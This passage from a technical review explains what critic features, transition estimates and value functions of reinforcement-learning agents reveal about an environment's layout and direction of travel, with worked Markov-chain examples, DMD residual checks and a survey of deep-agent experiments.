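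Beckenbach and colleagues warn that this comparison is not a benchmark, because G-PCCA does not try to maximise net flow. Their own method is slow. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. After an hour on the 200-state gene model, the solver had shown only that no other answer could score more than about 1.7 times as high as its own. G-PCCA took less than a second.

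### What an interpreter of a critic lacks

All these methods need a good estimate of P. Koltai and colleagues had five million pairs of points for 683 squares, about 7,300 per square, and could start a simulation wherever they needed more data. An interpreter can record a trained agent's transitions, but the agent rarely visits states that its policy avoids. If its observations are images, almost every one may occur only once. The interpreter then has to merge observations into states before counting transitions, and the choice of what to merge partly determines the layout that the analysis was meant to find.

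Transitions missing from the data can change the result qualitatively. Wehlitz, Pavliotis and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics*, modelled particles that gather into clumps. In 1,000 simulated runs, the last remaining clump never broke up, so the estimated chain had one absorbing state and all others were transient. They note that non-reversible chains need singular vectors or a Schur decomposition. Because they knew from the physics that the true process was reversible, they instead forced the estimate to be reversible.

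An interpreter usually has no such knowledge about an agent. If the data contain no exit from some region, G-PCCA will still run, but it will report a sink that the agent may in fact leave. The method of Beckenbach and colleagues fails in this case because it depends on the stationary distribution. If the region is a single state, the estimated distribution has all its weight on that state, and the net flow between any two groups is zero.

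## Which representations avoid a policy's eigenvectors altogether?

The methods so far are attempts to find a better decomposition of the transition matrix of the agent's policy, or of a closely related matrix. Some researchers instead change what the agent learns. This can make direction easy to read, but an interpreter usually loses something else.

### One column for each end state

Esterhuysen and Jonsson developed the terminal representation for problems in which the agent has a default policy and pays a penalty for departing from it. The penalty is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen next-state probabilities are from the default ones. Every state except the end states has a negative reward r(s). In this setting, the exponentiated optimal values e^(V/τ) satisfy a linear equation.

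Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries e^(r(s)/τ) for the ordinary states. Let P_S contain the default policy's transition probabilities between ordinary states, and P_T those from ordinary states to end states. The terminal representation is

M = (D⁻¹ − P_S)⁻¹P_T.

The matrix M has a row for each ordinary state and a column for each end state. Multiplying M by the exponentiated rewards of the end states gives the exponentiated optimal values, so when those rewards change, an agent can compute the new optimal values without further learning.

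The formula is equivalent to M = DP_T + DP_S M. Each step contributes a factor e^(r(s)/τ), and entry (s, g) is the average product of these factors over paths from s, with paths that don't end in g counted as zero. If every step has the same reward, the factor is a constant that acts like γ, so each path that ends in g contributes γ raised to the number of steps.

In the five-state corridor with a factor of 0.9, the only column is 0.66, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9 for states 1 to 4. It orders the states and gives the exact number of steps from each one to the end, neither of which the corridor's two eigenvectors can do. With equal step costs, such a column is the value function for a reward of 1 on reaching that end state.

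A column can also show drift. If state 0 of the eight-state ring is an end state, with p = 0.9 and the same factor, state 7 gets 0.88 and state 1 gets 0.47, because the agent drifts from 7 into 0 but usually has to go all the way round from 1. At p = 0.1 the two values swap. The column does not order the whole ring, because state 2 also gets 0.47, and an interpreter would need a second marked state to separate it from state 1.

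The method does not require reversibility because M is not square and therefore has no eigenvectors. The agent uses M's columns directly and can learn them from single transitions. Esterhuysen and Jonsson prove that this learning converges for any transition probabilities, because each averaged update shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed factor.

### Distances that depend on direction

With equal step costs, dividing the logarithm of an entry of M by the logarithm of the step factor gives a distance in steps. On the biased ring above, the distance is 1.2 from state 0 to state 1 but 7.2 from state 1 to state 0. This distance is a quasimetric, which means that it obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct distance) but can differ between the two directions. The expected number of steps from one state to another is also a quasimetric, with values of 1.25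 and 7.6 for the same two journeys.

This distance accounts for one-way routes, but an interpreter can't draw it as an ordinary map, where the distance between two points is the same in both directions. States 0 and 1 are 1.2 steps apart in one direction and 7.2 in the other. In the corridor, the distance back is infinite.

### Terminal and default representations

The terminal representation is closely related to the default representation, which is

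Z = (D⁻¹ − P)⁻¹,

where P and D now cover all states, and end states have no outgoing transitions. If all rewards are equal, Z is a multiple of the successor representation (SR) and has the same eigenvectors as P. It therefore has the same problems when P is not reversible.

*DROGO* (Tse and Machado, 2026) explains that, in practice, researchers replace P with (P + Pᵀ)/2 to keep the eigenvectors real. Tse and Machado train a network to approximate the leading eigenvector u with the graph drawing objective plus a penalty Σ e^(−r(s)/τ)u(s)². The penalty pushes u towards zero where rewards are low, so u reflects both layout and reward. It is also positive everywhere, so its signs cannot separate rooms.

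Esterhuysen and Jonsson relate their columns to the leading eigenvector of Z without symmetrising. Let β be the exponentiated reward of the best end state, m its column of M, and Z_S the part of Z for ordinary states. If β exceeds the modulus of every eigenvalue of Z_S, the eigenvector's entries for ordinary states are

m + β⁻¹Z_S m + β⁻²Z_S² m + …

Esterhuysen and Jonsson conclude that the column captures the same information as the eigenvector, but the later terms can make the two very different. In the five-state corridor with a step factor of 0.9 and an end reward of 0, β is 1 and the theorem applies. The eigenvector is 6561, 729, 81, 9 and 1, so it falls towards the goal while the column rises. The eigenvector rises towards the goal only if β is greater than 9, which means that the end reward must exceed the total penalty for about 21 steps. This is also the simpler sufficient condition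 that they give for their theorem.

In their experiments on a four-room grid with goals worth 1 to 4, options built from all the columns earned a higher average reward than options from the SR or the default representation. A column also worked as well as the default representation's eigenvector when used as an extra reward to guide an agent to a goal. The table shows returns, in thousands, when the agent received an exploration bonus based on the size of each representation.

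| Task | No bonus | SR | Default | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 23 | 98 | 2,933 | 2,906 |
| SixArms | 276 | 678 | 3,127 | 2,443 |

These are good results for a smaller matrix, but the experiments do not vary how reversible the environment is, so they do not show that avoiding eigenvectors caused the gains.

The main limitation is that someone must specify the end states. Esterhuysen and Jonsson suggest that other states, such as bottlenecks, could be marked, but they leave finding them automatically to future work. An interpreter who is trying to find the bottlenecks cannot mark them in advance. A second limitation is that M describes the default policy. Substituting a trained policy's transition probabilities would show how that agent reaches each end state, but M would no longer give the optimal values.

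### One set of waves for every action

Yu and colleagues use a full set of eigenvectors that do not depend on the policy. These are the Fourier waves shared by all actions that have the same effect everywhere, so only the eigenvalues differ between those actions.

On a ring of four states, an agent known to be in state 0 has the distribution (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the average of four waves whose value at state j is i^(kj), for k = 0 to 3. If the agent stays put with probability ½ and slips one state in each direction with probability ¼, one step multiplies the waves by the real numbers 1, ½, 0 and ½, respectively. If the agent also moves v states clockwise, the step further multiplies wave k by e^(−2πikv/4).

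| Wave k | Slipping only | Plus one step clockwise | Plus one step anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | −½i | ½i |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ½ | ½i | −½i |

Averaging the four waves with the clockwise multipliers gives (¼, ½, ¼, 0), as it should. The anticlockwise multipliers give (¼, 0, ¼, ½). The two actions differ only in the signs of the imaginary numbers, so all information about direction is in the eigenvalues. (Predictions of values rather than probabilities use the complex conjugates of these multipliers.)

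Yu and colleagues use the same calculation in two dimensions to define a "sense of direction", the heading that maximises the discounted number of future visits to a goal. They propose that grid cells in the brain combine such waves, and that animals can therefore reuse them in new environments. Someone interpreting such a system could read an action's direction from the phases of its eigenvalues. But the waves are identical in all open environments of the same size, so they contain no information about rooms or doors.

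Walls break the assumption that moves have the same effect everywhere. If a wall separates the last and first states of a ring, and an agent that walks into it stays where it is, then without slipping the clockwise action produces the one-way corridor and the anticlockwise action produces its mirror image. The constant vector is the only eigenvector they share.

Yu and colleagues handle barriers and room boundaries in two ways. For a small barrier, they compute the SR as if the barrier were absent, then correct it with the Woodbury formula, which updates a matrix inverse after a change to a few rows. On a 10 × 10 grid with a constant wind, the corrected SR led the agent around the barrier by the shortest path. They embed a bounded room in a space at least twice as large in each dimension, whose edges wrap around. Both methods still calculate with waves, but the waves are no longer eigenvectors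 of the environment's actual transition matrix.

Yu and colleagues also tested the idea on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They gave a network 50 low-frequency waves as extra inputs, with learned multipliers that depended on the action and the state. This network learned faster than the standard one in five runs of 100 episodes. They call the result preliminary, and the extra inputs and parameters may account for some of the gain.

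### Separate vectors for departure and arrival

Forward-backward representations give each state s two vectors, F(s) for when s is the starting state and B(s) for when s is the state reached. Training makes the inner product F(s)ᵀB(s′) approximate the SR entry for going from s to s′, up to a weighting of states. Having two vectors per state lets this inner product differ from the one for going from s′ to s, whereas a single vector per state would make them equal.

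On the eight-state ring with p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, three-dimensional vectors are enough to show the drift. If they represent the constant and the longest pair of waves, the inner product is 1.64 from state 0 to state 1 and 1.18 from state 1 to state 0, compared with exact SR entries of 1.63 and 0.87. As with pairs of singular vectors, the direction comes from the shift between the waves in F and those in B, so a plot of F alone will not show it. Individual columns of F, like a critic's features, have no fixed meaning, so it is better to compare inner products between states.

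These representations do not always avoid the eigenvectors of P. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) show in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* that whether they do depends on the training rule. Forward TD learning extends known paths by adding a transition at the start, while backward TD learning adds one at the end. If every state has its own freely adjustable vectors, training can stop at the following points.

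| Rule for F | Rule for B | Where training can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Forward | Invariant subspaces of P |
| Forward | Backward | Truncated singular value decompositions of the SR |
| Backward | Backward | Invariant subspaces of probability densities |
| Backward | Forward | Any subspace, if the data follow the stationary distribution |

In the five-state corridor, if F and B both use forward learning, training with two independent features can stop only at subspaces that do not separate states 3, 4 and 5. If B uses backward learning instead, training can stop at the leading singular vectors of the SR, which separate these states. The architecture is the same in both cases, so an interpreter also needs to know the training method.

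With few features, the approximation also loses fine detail. Blier and colleagues suggest adding an ordinary value function, trained by TD learning, to capture what the approximation misses for a particular reward. The forward and backward vectors would then describe long-range structure, and an interpreter who examined only those vectors could miss local details contained in the added function.

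### One representation for many policies

The method in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) also makes F depend on an action and a task vector z. Each z has its own policy, which chooses the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀz. A new reward determines z through B, so the agent can pursue that reward without further training. F therefore describes a different transition matrix for each task, and all tasks share the same B.

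Because the SR has full rank, representing it exactly requires at least as many features as there are state-action pairs. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* shows that with fewer features, errors in the optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Convergence is also uncertain, because F determines the policies, which in turn determine the targets for F. The proposed remedy is to learn F and B only for the policy that collected the data. In small test problems, this version's errors were 100,000 times smaller, and across ten control domains its average performance on new rewards was 24% better. Using one policy also gives an interpreter a single transition matrix to compare with the features.

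Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction*, connect the difficulty of training to the spectrum of P. They argue that bootstrapping amplifies errors in fast-changing patterns, and propose repeating each action k times to suppress those patterns. In a revised version, Azad and colleagues bound the error from using only d features by a multiple of

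κ/(1 − γᵏ|λ_(d+1)|),

where κ is the eigenvector condition number and λ_(d+1) is the eigenvalue with the (d + 1)-th largest modulus, both for the chain with repeated actions. Separate terms cover imperfect training and the loss of fine control.

The bound allows complex eigenvalues but can be very loose. For the eight-state ring with p = 0.9, γ = 0.9, three features and no repetition, the bound is 5.4, while the largest singular value left out of the SR is 0.81. The bound ranks patterns by modulus and does not account for the cancellation that rotation causes. It also gives no information for defective matrices, which Azad and colleagues regard as rare exceptions, although greedy policies often produce them.

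They tested action repetition in three continuous mazes. In the four-room maze, increasing the number of features from 25 to 400 without repetition did not improve performance. Repeating actions 5 to 10 times helped across a range of settings, but longer repetition eventually hurt. Repetition also makes the agent look further ahead if the discount per decision stays the same, but in the first version of the paper, ten repeats still did better than none when both agents had a horizon of 100 steps.

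Repeating actions can simplify the spectrum but erase information about the environment's layout. If an agent in the five-state corridor repeats its move four times, every state leads directly to the last one. The new transition matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, but it no longer contains the order of the first four states. On the pure cycle, repetition does not simplify the spectrum, because every eigenvalue keeps a modulus of 1.

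## What can an interpreter still read of an environment's layout from critic features?

The representations in the previous section were designed to show direction. Most agents have an ordinary critic, and an interpreter has to take its features as they are. How much of the layout the interpreter can read depends on whether they have only the features, the features and recorded transitions, or both of these plus the reward and the critic's value output.

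### Features alone

The last layer of a critic can undo any invertible mixing R of the features. Heat maps of single features are therefore unreliable, as are distances between feature vectors and the clusters that k-means finds in them, because all of these change when ΦR replaces Φ. Only the span of Φ's columns, the set of functions that can be written as linear combinations of them, stays the same.

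An interpreter can plot the span itself through the projection matrix Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ, which is the same for every R. Row i is the closest that the features can come to a function that is 1 in state i and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that the features in the two-room example span the constant and the room-separating pattern. The row for square 1 is then 0.38, 0.38, 0.29, 0.04, −0.05, −0.05, and the rooms are visible however the network has mixed its features. (If the last layer has a bias term, the constant function belongs in the span even if no feature is constant.)

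Direction is harder to read from critic features. On the biased ring, the clockwise and anticlockwise policies have the same invariant subspaces. Let P be the transition matrix when a clockwise step has probability p, so that Pᵀ is the matrix when it has probability 1 − p. Both matrices have the Fourier waves fₖ as eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λₖ for P and their complex conjugates λ̄ₖ for Pᵀ.

1. Some polynomial q satisfies q(λₖ) = λ̄ₖ for every k. The one of lowest degree has real coefficients, because the eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs.
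2. The matrices q(P) and Pᵀ have the same effect on every wave. The waves form a basis, so q(P) = Pᵀ.
3. If P maps a subspace into itself, so do P², P³ and every combination of them, including q(P). The subspace is therefore invariant under Pᵀ too.

Exchanging P and Pᵀ gives the converse. If TD features have converged to an invariant subspace, an interpreter cannot determine from their span which way the agent moves around the ring.

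The proof requires P to be normal, so it doesn't apply to the one-way corridor, where P is not normal. In that corridor, the two-dimensional invariant subspace that contains the constant also contains the indicator of the first state. In the mirror-image corridor it contains the indicator of the last state, so the span shows which end the agent leaves. But to draw that conclusion, an interpreter would have to know that the span is invariant, and features alone can't establish that. Every subspace is invariant under the identity matrix, the transition matrix of an agent that never moves.

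### The fitted latent matrix

Recorded transitions make it possible to test invariance. If the diagonal matrix Ξ again contains the share of the data that starts in each state, the fitted latent matrix is

M = (ΦᵀΞΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀΞPΦ.

If φ(s) is the feature vector of state s, then φ(s)ᵀM is the best linear prediction, in weighted least squares, of the features one step later. The interpreter can compute M without P by averaging φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ and φ(s)φ(s′)ᵀ over the recorded steps from s to s′, then multiplying the second average by the inverse of the first. They also don't need to decide which observations count as the same state, which was a serious obstacle to estimating P from images.

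Mixing the features does not affect the eigenvalues of M. Substituting ΦR for Φ in the definition turns M into R⁻¹MR, which has the same eigenvalues. If the span is invariant, so that PΦ = ΦΛ for some matrix Λ, the definition reduces to M = Λ. Any eigenvector u of M then satisfies

PΦu = ΦMu = λΦu,

so λ is an eigenvalue of P, and Φu is the corresponding eigenvector, with one value per state.

As an example, take the three-state cycle 1→2→3→1 and a critic with these two features:

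| State | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

The feature vector (1, 0) is always followed by (0, 1), so the first row of M is (0, 1). The vector (0, 1) is followed by (−1, −1), which is the second row. These two rows also predict the step from state 3 back to state 1 correctly, so the fit is exact. The eigenvalues solve λ² + λ + 1 = 0, so they are −0.5 ± 0.866i, with modulus 1 and angle ±120°. The pattern therefore never fades, and it repeats every 360/120 = 3 steps.

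The eigenvector for the eigenvalue with the positive angle is u = (1, λ), and Φu takes the values 1, λ and λ² on the three states. The phases are 0°, 120° and 240°, in the order the agent visits the states. If the agent went round in the opposite direction, M would have the same eigenvalues, but the phases for this eigenvalue, listed in the same state order, would be 0°, 240° and 120°.

The apparent period can differ from the time a lap takes. If the agent stays where it is on a tenth of its steps, the angle falls to 114° and the apparent period is 3.15 steps, while an average lap takes 3.33. A pair of eigenvalues can also belong to a wave with several peaks. On an eight-state ring with p = 1, the eigenvalues ±i have a period of four steps, although a lap takes eight. Counting the full turns that the phase of Φu makes around the loop gives the number of peaks.

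M exists whether or not the span is invariant, and its eigenvalues can mislead when it is not. Suppose that a critic on the eight-state ring with p = 0.9 has settled, for the moment, on the constant and one of the longest waves. The eigenvalues of M are then 1 and 0.707, exactly as they would be on the unbiased ring. All the drift has gone into the residual

PΦ − ΦM,

which is 0.566 times the wave that the features lack. On the unbiased ring the residual is zero. Someone who looked only at the eigenvalues would conclude that the agent does not circulate.

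### Checking the fit

Researchers in fluid mechanics have used the same calculation for years under the name dynamic mode decomposition (DMD). *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Tu, Rowley and colleagues, 2013) defines it for pairs of measurement vectors x and y. DMD finds the matrix A for which Ax best predicts y, then computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A. If x and y are the feature vectors of successive states, A is the transpose of M. The pairs need not form a sequence, so an interpreter can use shuffled transitions from an agent's memory.

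Complex eigenvalues are routine in this field. *Data-driven model order reduction for structures with piecewise linear nonlinearity* (2026) notes that most of them come in conjugate pairs and derives a frequency and a damping ratio for each mode. But the modes that DMD software returns are eigenvectors of A, which are patterns across features and change with the mixture. An interpreter of a critic who wants a map over states should use Φu instead, where u is an eigenvector of M.

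Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022), in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, argue that DMD users often wrongly assume an invariant subspace, and that some of the resulting eigenvalues are unrelated to the system. They compute the relative residual ‖Pf − λf‖/‖f‖ for each eigenvalue λ and its function f = Φu, and discard the pairs whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance. Colbrook and Townsend (2021) introduced the method in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*, and also intend it as a check on learned features, such as the critic features here.

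The check fails if there is too little data. With 512 features and 512 transitions, M can fit every transition perfectly if the feature vectors are linearly independent, so all residuals are zero whatever the network has learned. The interpreter should therefore compute the residuals on transitions not used to fit M.

Randomness causes the opposite error. Colbrook, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond expectations*, show that the squared residual from single transitions equals the true squared residual plus the average variance of f at the next state. On the eight-state ring with p = 0.9, the longest complex wave is an exact eigenvector, yet single transitions give a residual of √(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.42, so an interpreter would wrongly reject it. Sampling two independent next states from the same starting state and multiplying their errors, instead of squaring one, averages out the noise. This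 requires a simulator that can return to a given state, or enough data to pool nearly identical states.

Where neither is available, reweighting the data is an easier test. If the span is invariant, M is the same for every weighting Ξ. Conversely, if no reweighting changes M, the residual is zero in every state whose feature vector is not zero. The earlier two-state chain, where TD learning diverged with the leading singular vector (0.53, 0.85) as its only feature, fails this test. M is 1.09 when both states have equal weight, and it rises from 1 to 1.31 as the weight moves from state 2 to state 1. A fitted eigenvalue above 1 is also a warning that the span is not invariant, since no transition matrix has an eigenvalue above 1.

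None of these checks distinguishes between what the critic has learned and what the data contain. If a critic has as many independent features as there are states, their span is always invariant and M has all the eigenvalues of P, even if the features are random. A small residual is evidence of learning only when there are far fewer features than states, or when an untrained network of the same size has a much larger residual.

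### The model inside a value function

M is also more than a diagnostic that the interpreter imposes from outside. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, prove that learning values with fixed features amounts to planning in the linear model that M defines. Let

r_Φ = (ΦᵀΞΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀΞr

be the weights that best predict the immediate reward from the features. In this model the value weights satisfy w = r_Φ + γMw, so w = (I − γM)⁻¹r_Φ. Substituting the definitions of M and r_Φ gives

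w = (ΦᵀΞ(I − γP)Φ)⁻¹ΦᵀΞr,

which is exactly where TD learning settles, if it converges. Once its last layer has converged, the critic thus values states as if the world followed M, although no step of training fits such a model.

How good is that model? Parr and colleagues split the Bellman error into two parts:

r + γPΦw − Φw = (r − Φr_Φ) + γ(PΦ − ΦM)w.

The first part is the error in predicting the reward, and the second is the residual weighted by w. Both can be large while their sum is zero. Suppose the critic's only feature is the true value function of the three-state cycle, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in state 1 as before. Then M = 0.989, and the model's rewards are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.36 instead of 1, 0 and 0. In this model almost nothing changes and every state gives about the same reward, yet the values are exact. Accurate value predictions are therefore no evidence that M resembles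 the environment.

The reverse mismatch occurred in Parr and colleagues' experiments. On a version of blackjack, the smoothest eigenvectors of an undirected graph formed a nearly invariant subspace, so the feature error was close to zero. But the eigenvectors could not represent the reward until almost all of them were included, and the value functions were poor. In the two-room grid, the transition matrix of an optimal policy was not diagonalisable, and the graph eigenvectors had large reward and feature errors that partly cancelled each other.

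*Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (2019) gives a condition that rules out such cancellation. It shows that features support an exact linear transition model if and only if a linear model of action values has zero Bellman error for every function the features can represent. A critic trained on a single reward needs to be accurate for only one of these functions.

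### What a single reward leaves out

The value function V is a discounted sum of r, Pr, P²r and so on, so it lies in their span. This span, the Krylov space of the reward, is the smallest subspace that contains r and is invariant under P. A critic trained on that reward only has to represent V, so it needs no features outside this space, though it may well learn more of the space on the way to V. Parr and colleagues show that an algorithm that starts from the reward and keeps adding its current Bellman error as a new feature builds exactly this space, one dimension at a time.

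The position of the reward therefore limits what an interpreter can find. In the one-way corridor, a reward in the last state lets the Krylov functions separate all the states. If the reward is in the first state instead, Pr = 0, because no state leads there. The Krylov space then has a single dimension, so a perfect critic can give all the later states identical features.

Because of symmetry, even the slowest pattern in an environment can be missing from the critic's features. If the two-room example has a reward of 1 in squares 1 and 6, which are mirror images, every function in the Krylov space has the same value in corresponding squares of the two rooms. The pattern that separates the rooms has opposite values in those squares, so it isn't needed to represent the value function. An interpreter who finds no trace of two rooms in the features therefore can't infer that there is only one.

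A network may still keep such information because its inputs contain it or training never removed it. The Krylov space bounds what the reward requires a critic to represent, and what an interpreter can count on finding.

With only the first k functions r, Pr, …, Pᵏ⁻¹r as features, M can fail to predict only the last one. Ghosh and Bellemare point out that this error is small when the expected reward k steps ahead can be predicted from the expected rewards at earlier steps. These features do badly when rewards are sparse and distant. In the corridor with a reward at the end, for example, the error remains until the features separate every state.

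### Reading the value output

On the one-way ring, the reward also makes the direction of travel visible in the value function, whereas invariant features don't show it. With eight states, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in state 0, the values are as follows.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise agent | 1.76 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.58 |
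| Anticlockwise agent | 1.76 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The value rises in the direction of travel until the agent reaches the reward, then drops sharply. The two critics can have the same features and differ only in their last-layer weights.

This reading works only if the interpreter knows the reward. For any transition matrix P, the reward r = V − γPV makes V the correct value function. For example, the clockwise agent's values would also be correct for an anticlockwise agent that received −0.74 in state 1 and small positive rewards everywhere else.

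When the reward is known and each state has a single successor s′, the successor's value must be (V(s) − r(s))/γ. For state 7 of the clockwise agent this is 1.58/0.9 = 1.76, and only state 0 has that value. All eight values differ, so the same calculation recovers the whole ring without any recorded transitions. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) applies this inversion of the Bellman equation to trained action values. The method fails where states share a value, as corresponding squares do in the symmetric two-room task. It can also fail when transitions are random, because V gives only one equation per state and a row of P may have many unknown entries. One equation is enough on the biased ring if the interpreter already knows which states are neighbours, because p is then the only unknown.

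More rewards supply more equations. If the columns of a square matrix G are linearly independent rewards, one for each state, and the columns of V_G are their value functions, then

P = (V_G − G)V_G⁻¹/γ,

and nothing about P remains hidden. Agents trained to reach many different goals come closer to this case. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which their action values determine the environment's dynamics, including random and continuous ones, and introduces a method called P-learning to extract them. The result does not cover environments that the agent observes only partially. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the policy of a sufficiently capable goal-reaching agent determines the transition probabilities up to a bounded error. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, the bound is trivial.

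An ordinary critic with one reward has no such guarantee, but its output can still be informative. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) changes one thing at a time in states of Crafter, a survival game, and records how the critic's value responds. The critic had learned when a diamond is collectible and that food and water affect health. The evidence supports only the claim that the value depends on these facts in the right way, though the paper calls this a world model. These facts bear on reward, as the Krylov argument would predict. The cycle example shows that a critic's values can be correct even when its model of what happens next is wrong.

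### Policies, replay and noise

Even when recovered perfectly, P describes the agent and the environment together, so a route that the agent never takes can look like a wall, as it did for the greedy agent on the empty grid. The interpreter can still draw conclusions about how this agent moves, including any loop it follows. To study the environment itself, the interpreter can fit a separate M to the transitions of each action, if the data contain every action in enough states. The span then has to be invariant under each action, which is a much stronger requirement where walls leave opposite actions with only the constant eigenvector in common.

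The policy also changes during training. Koltai and colleagues distinguish systems whose laws change over time from systems with fixed but non-reversible laws, and both from reversible systems whose data are not yet representative. A learning agent can produce a system that is both time-varying and non-reversible. Suppose that half the recorded steps on the eight-state ring come from an early policy with p = 0.1 and half from a later one with p = 0.9, spread evenly over the states. The pooled transitions are those of an unbiased ring, so every eigenvalue of M is real and the analysis does not show the circulation, although the agent circulated throughout. The span is unchanged because the two policies have the same invariant subspaces, so it still shows that the states are arranged in a ring.

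Recording new transitions with the final policy restores the conjugate pair. In other environments, where the invariant subspaces change with the policy, it may also produce a large residual, because the features still partly fit earlier policies. That residual would reflect the training history and would not prove that the critic learned nothing about transitions.

Many agents train on replayed data, a stored sample of past steps, which changes the weighting Ξ. If the span is exactly invariant, M stays the same. Otherwise the fitted eigenvalues change with the weights, and only those that remain stable under reweighting are worth interpreting. Old steps also contain the old policy's actions. This is less of a problem for a critic that values state-action pairs, because a stored step from a given state and action is still valid evidence about the environment, and the interpreter can draw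 the next action from the current policy.

Noise can distort the eigenvalues most when P is far from normal, because the Bauer–Fike bound then allows small errors to move them a long way. The residual test does not protect against this. Suppose two features in an eleven-state corridor are (1, 0, −¼, 0, …) and (0, ½, 0, −⅛, …), the real and imaginary parts of (0.5i)ʲ⁻¹ in state j. With equal state weights, the relative residual is below 0.001, and the eigenvalues of M are almost exactly ±0.5i, which suggests a damped cycle with a period of four steps. But the corridor has no cycle, and its only eigenvalues are 0 and 1.

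An interpreter can still read the order of the corridor's states from the values. With a reward at the end, the values rise by a factor of 1/γ per step, and a small error in them stays small. For conjugate pairs, the 2022 paper by Colbrook and colleagues suggests a further safeguard, the pseudospectrum. For each complex number λ, the interpreter finds the smallest relative residual that any function in the span can achieve, then marks the numbers where it is below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001 and features that span all functions, the marked region for the biased ring is a set of discs of radius 0.001 around its true eigenvalues, while for the eleven-state corridor it includes the whole disc of radius 0.48 around 0. A pair in a small, isolated region is good evidence of a cycle, but a pair inside a large filled region is no better supported than any other number there.

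## What has been observed in trained deep networks?

Most of the evidence so far comes from Markov chains small enough to write down as a matrix. Experiments on deep agents provide less direct evidence. The older ones tested whether an idea from the theory raises an agent's score, and researchers have only recently examined what trained features and values contain.

### Predicting backwards in DMLab-30

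Tang and colleagues tested their remedy for non-symmetric dynamics, which predicts features both forwards and backwards in time, on DMLab-30. This is a set of 30 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. One agent had to learn all 30 tasks at once, with no label identifying the current task. The baseline agent, BYOL-RL, summarises past observations with a recurrent network and predicts the encoding of an observation several steps ahead, given the actions in between. The new version adds a second recurrent network that processes the sequence in reverse and predicts earlier observations. Training weights both predictions equally.

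The two versions performed about equally well overall when averaged over three seeds. Backward prediction helped on roughly as many tasks as it hurt. On some tasks it raised the score by as much as 0.4, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

This is weak evidence about non-reversible dynamics. Tang and colleagues did not sort the tasks by reversibility, so it is unclear whether the gains came where the theory predicts them. The agent also differs from the one in the theory. A network that reads in reverse needs future observations, which an agent does not have when it acts. Backward prediction can therefore improve behaviour only through the layers that encode single observations, which both directions share. In the theory, the two sets of features are separate, and the difference between them reflects the direction of travel.

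### Random rewards on Atari

Tang and Munos tested whether a critic learns better features if it also has to predict the values of random rewards, each computed by an untrained network. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. On 15 Atari games with three seeds, the DQN with the extra predictions did marginally better than a DQN with a tuned learning rate.

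Using 16 random rewards gave the best scores, slightly ahead of 4, 64 and 256. In the theory, more rewards bring the reward matrix closer to the ideal case, in which the features settle on invariant subspaces. If that also happened in the Atari networks, it did not help their scores. Making the last layer learn faster usually lowered the scores. Tang and Munos suggest that a faster-learning last layer does much of the fitting, which leaves the features with less to learn from.

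Many Atari games are non-reversible. In Breakout, for example, a broken brick does not return when the ball bounces back. But we cannot tell from an agent's score whether its features followed the eigenvectors, the singular vectors or something else.

### From scores to geometry

Later work has mostly treated such predictions as training aids. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists auxiliary tasks as one of six classes of methods for learning features. Agents built directly on eigenvectors still tend to symmetrise the walk first. The agent in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) does this, and its predictions are exact for the symmetrised walk but only approximate for the policy.

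Other recent studies compare learned vectors with distances in a maze. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) computes the rank correlation between the distance separating two states' vectors and the number of steps between the states. This correlation depends heavily on the prediction horizon.

| Horizon | Pairs up to 8 steps apart | Pairs further apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
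| 16 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 4,096 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

A network can thus contain an excellent local map without a global one, or the reverse. These vectors come from a planning method rather than an ordinary critic. Also, a symmetric distance cannot represent a one-way route.

*Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) examines critics in a U-shaped maze, where a simulated four-legged robot must first move away from the goal to reach it. The paper notes that a high correlation between a critic's value and route length is not enough to show that the critic has learned the maze, because straight-line distance also correlates with route length. It therefore also checks the direction in which the critic's value rises as the robot's position changes.

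### What DQN and PPO treat as similar

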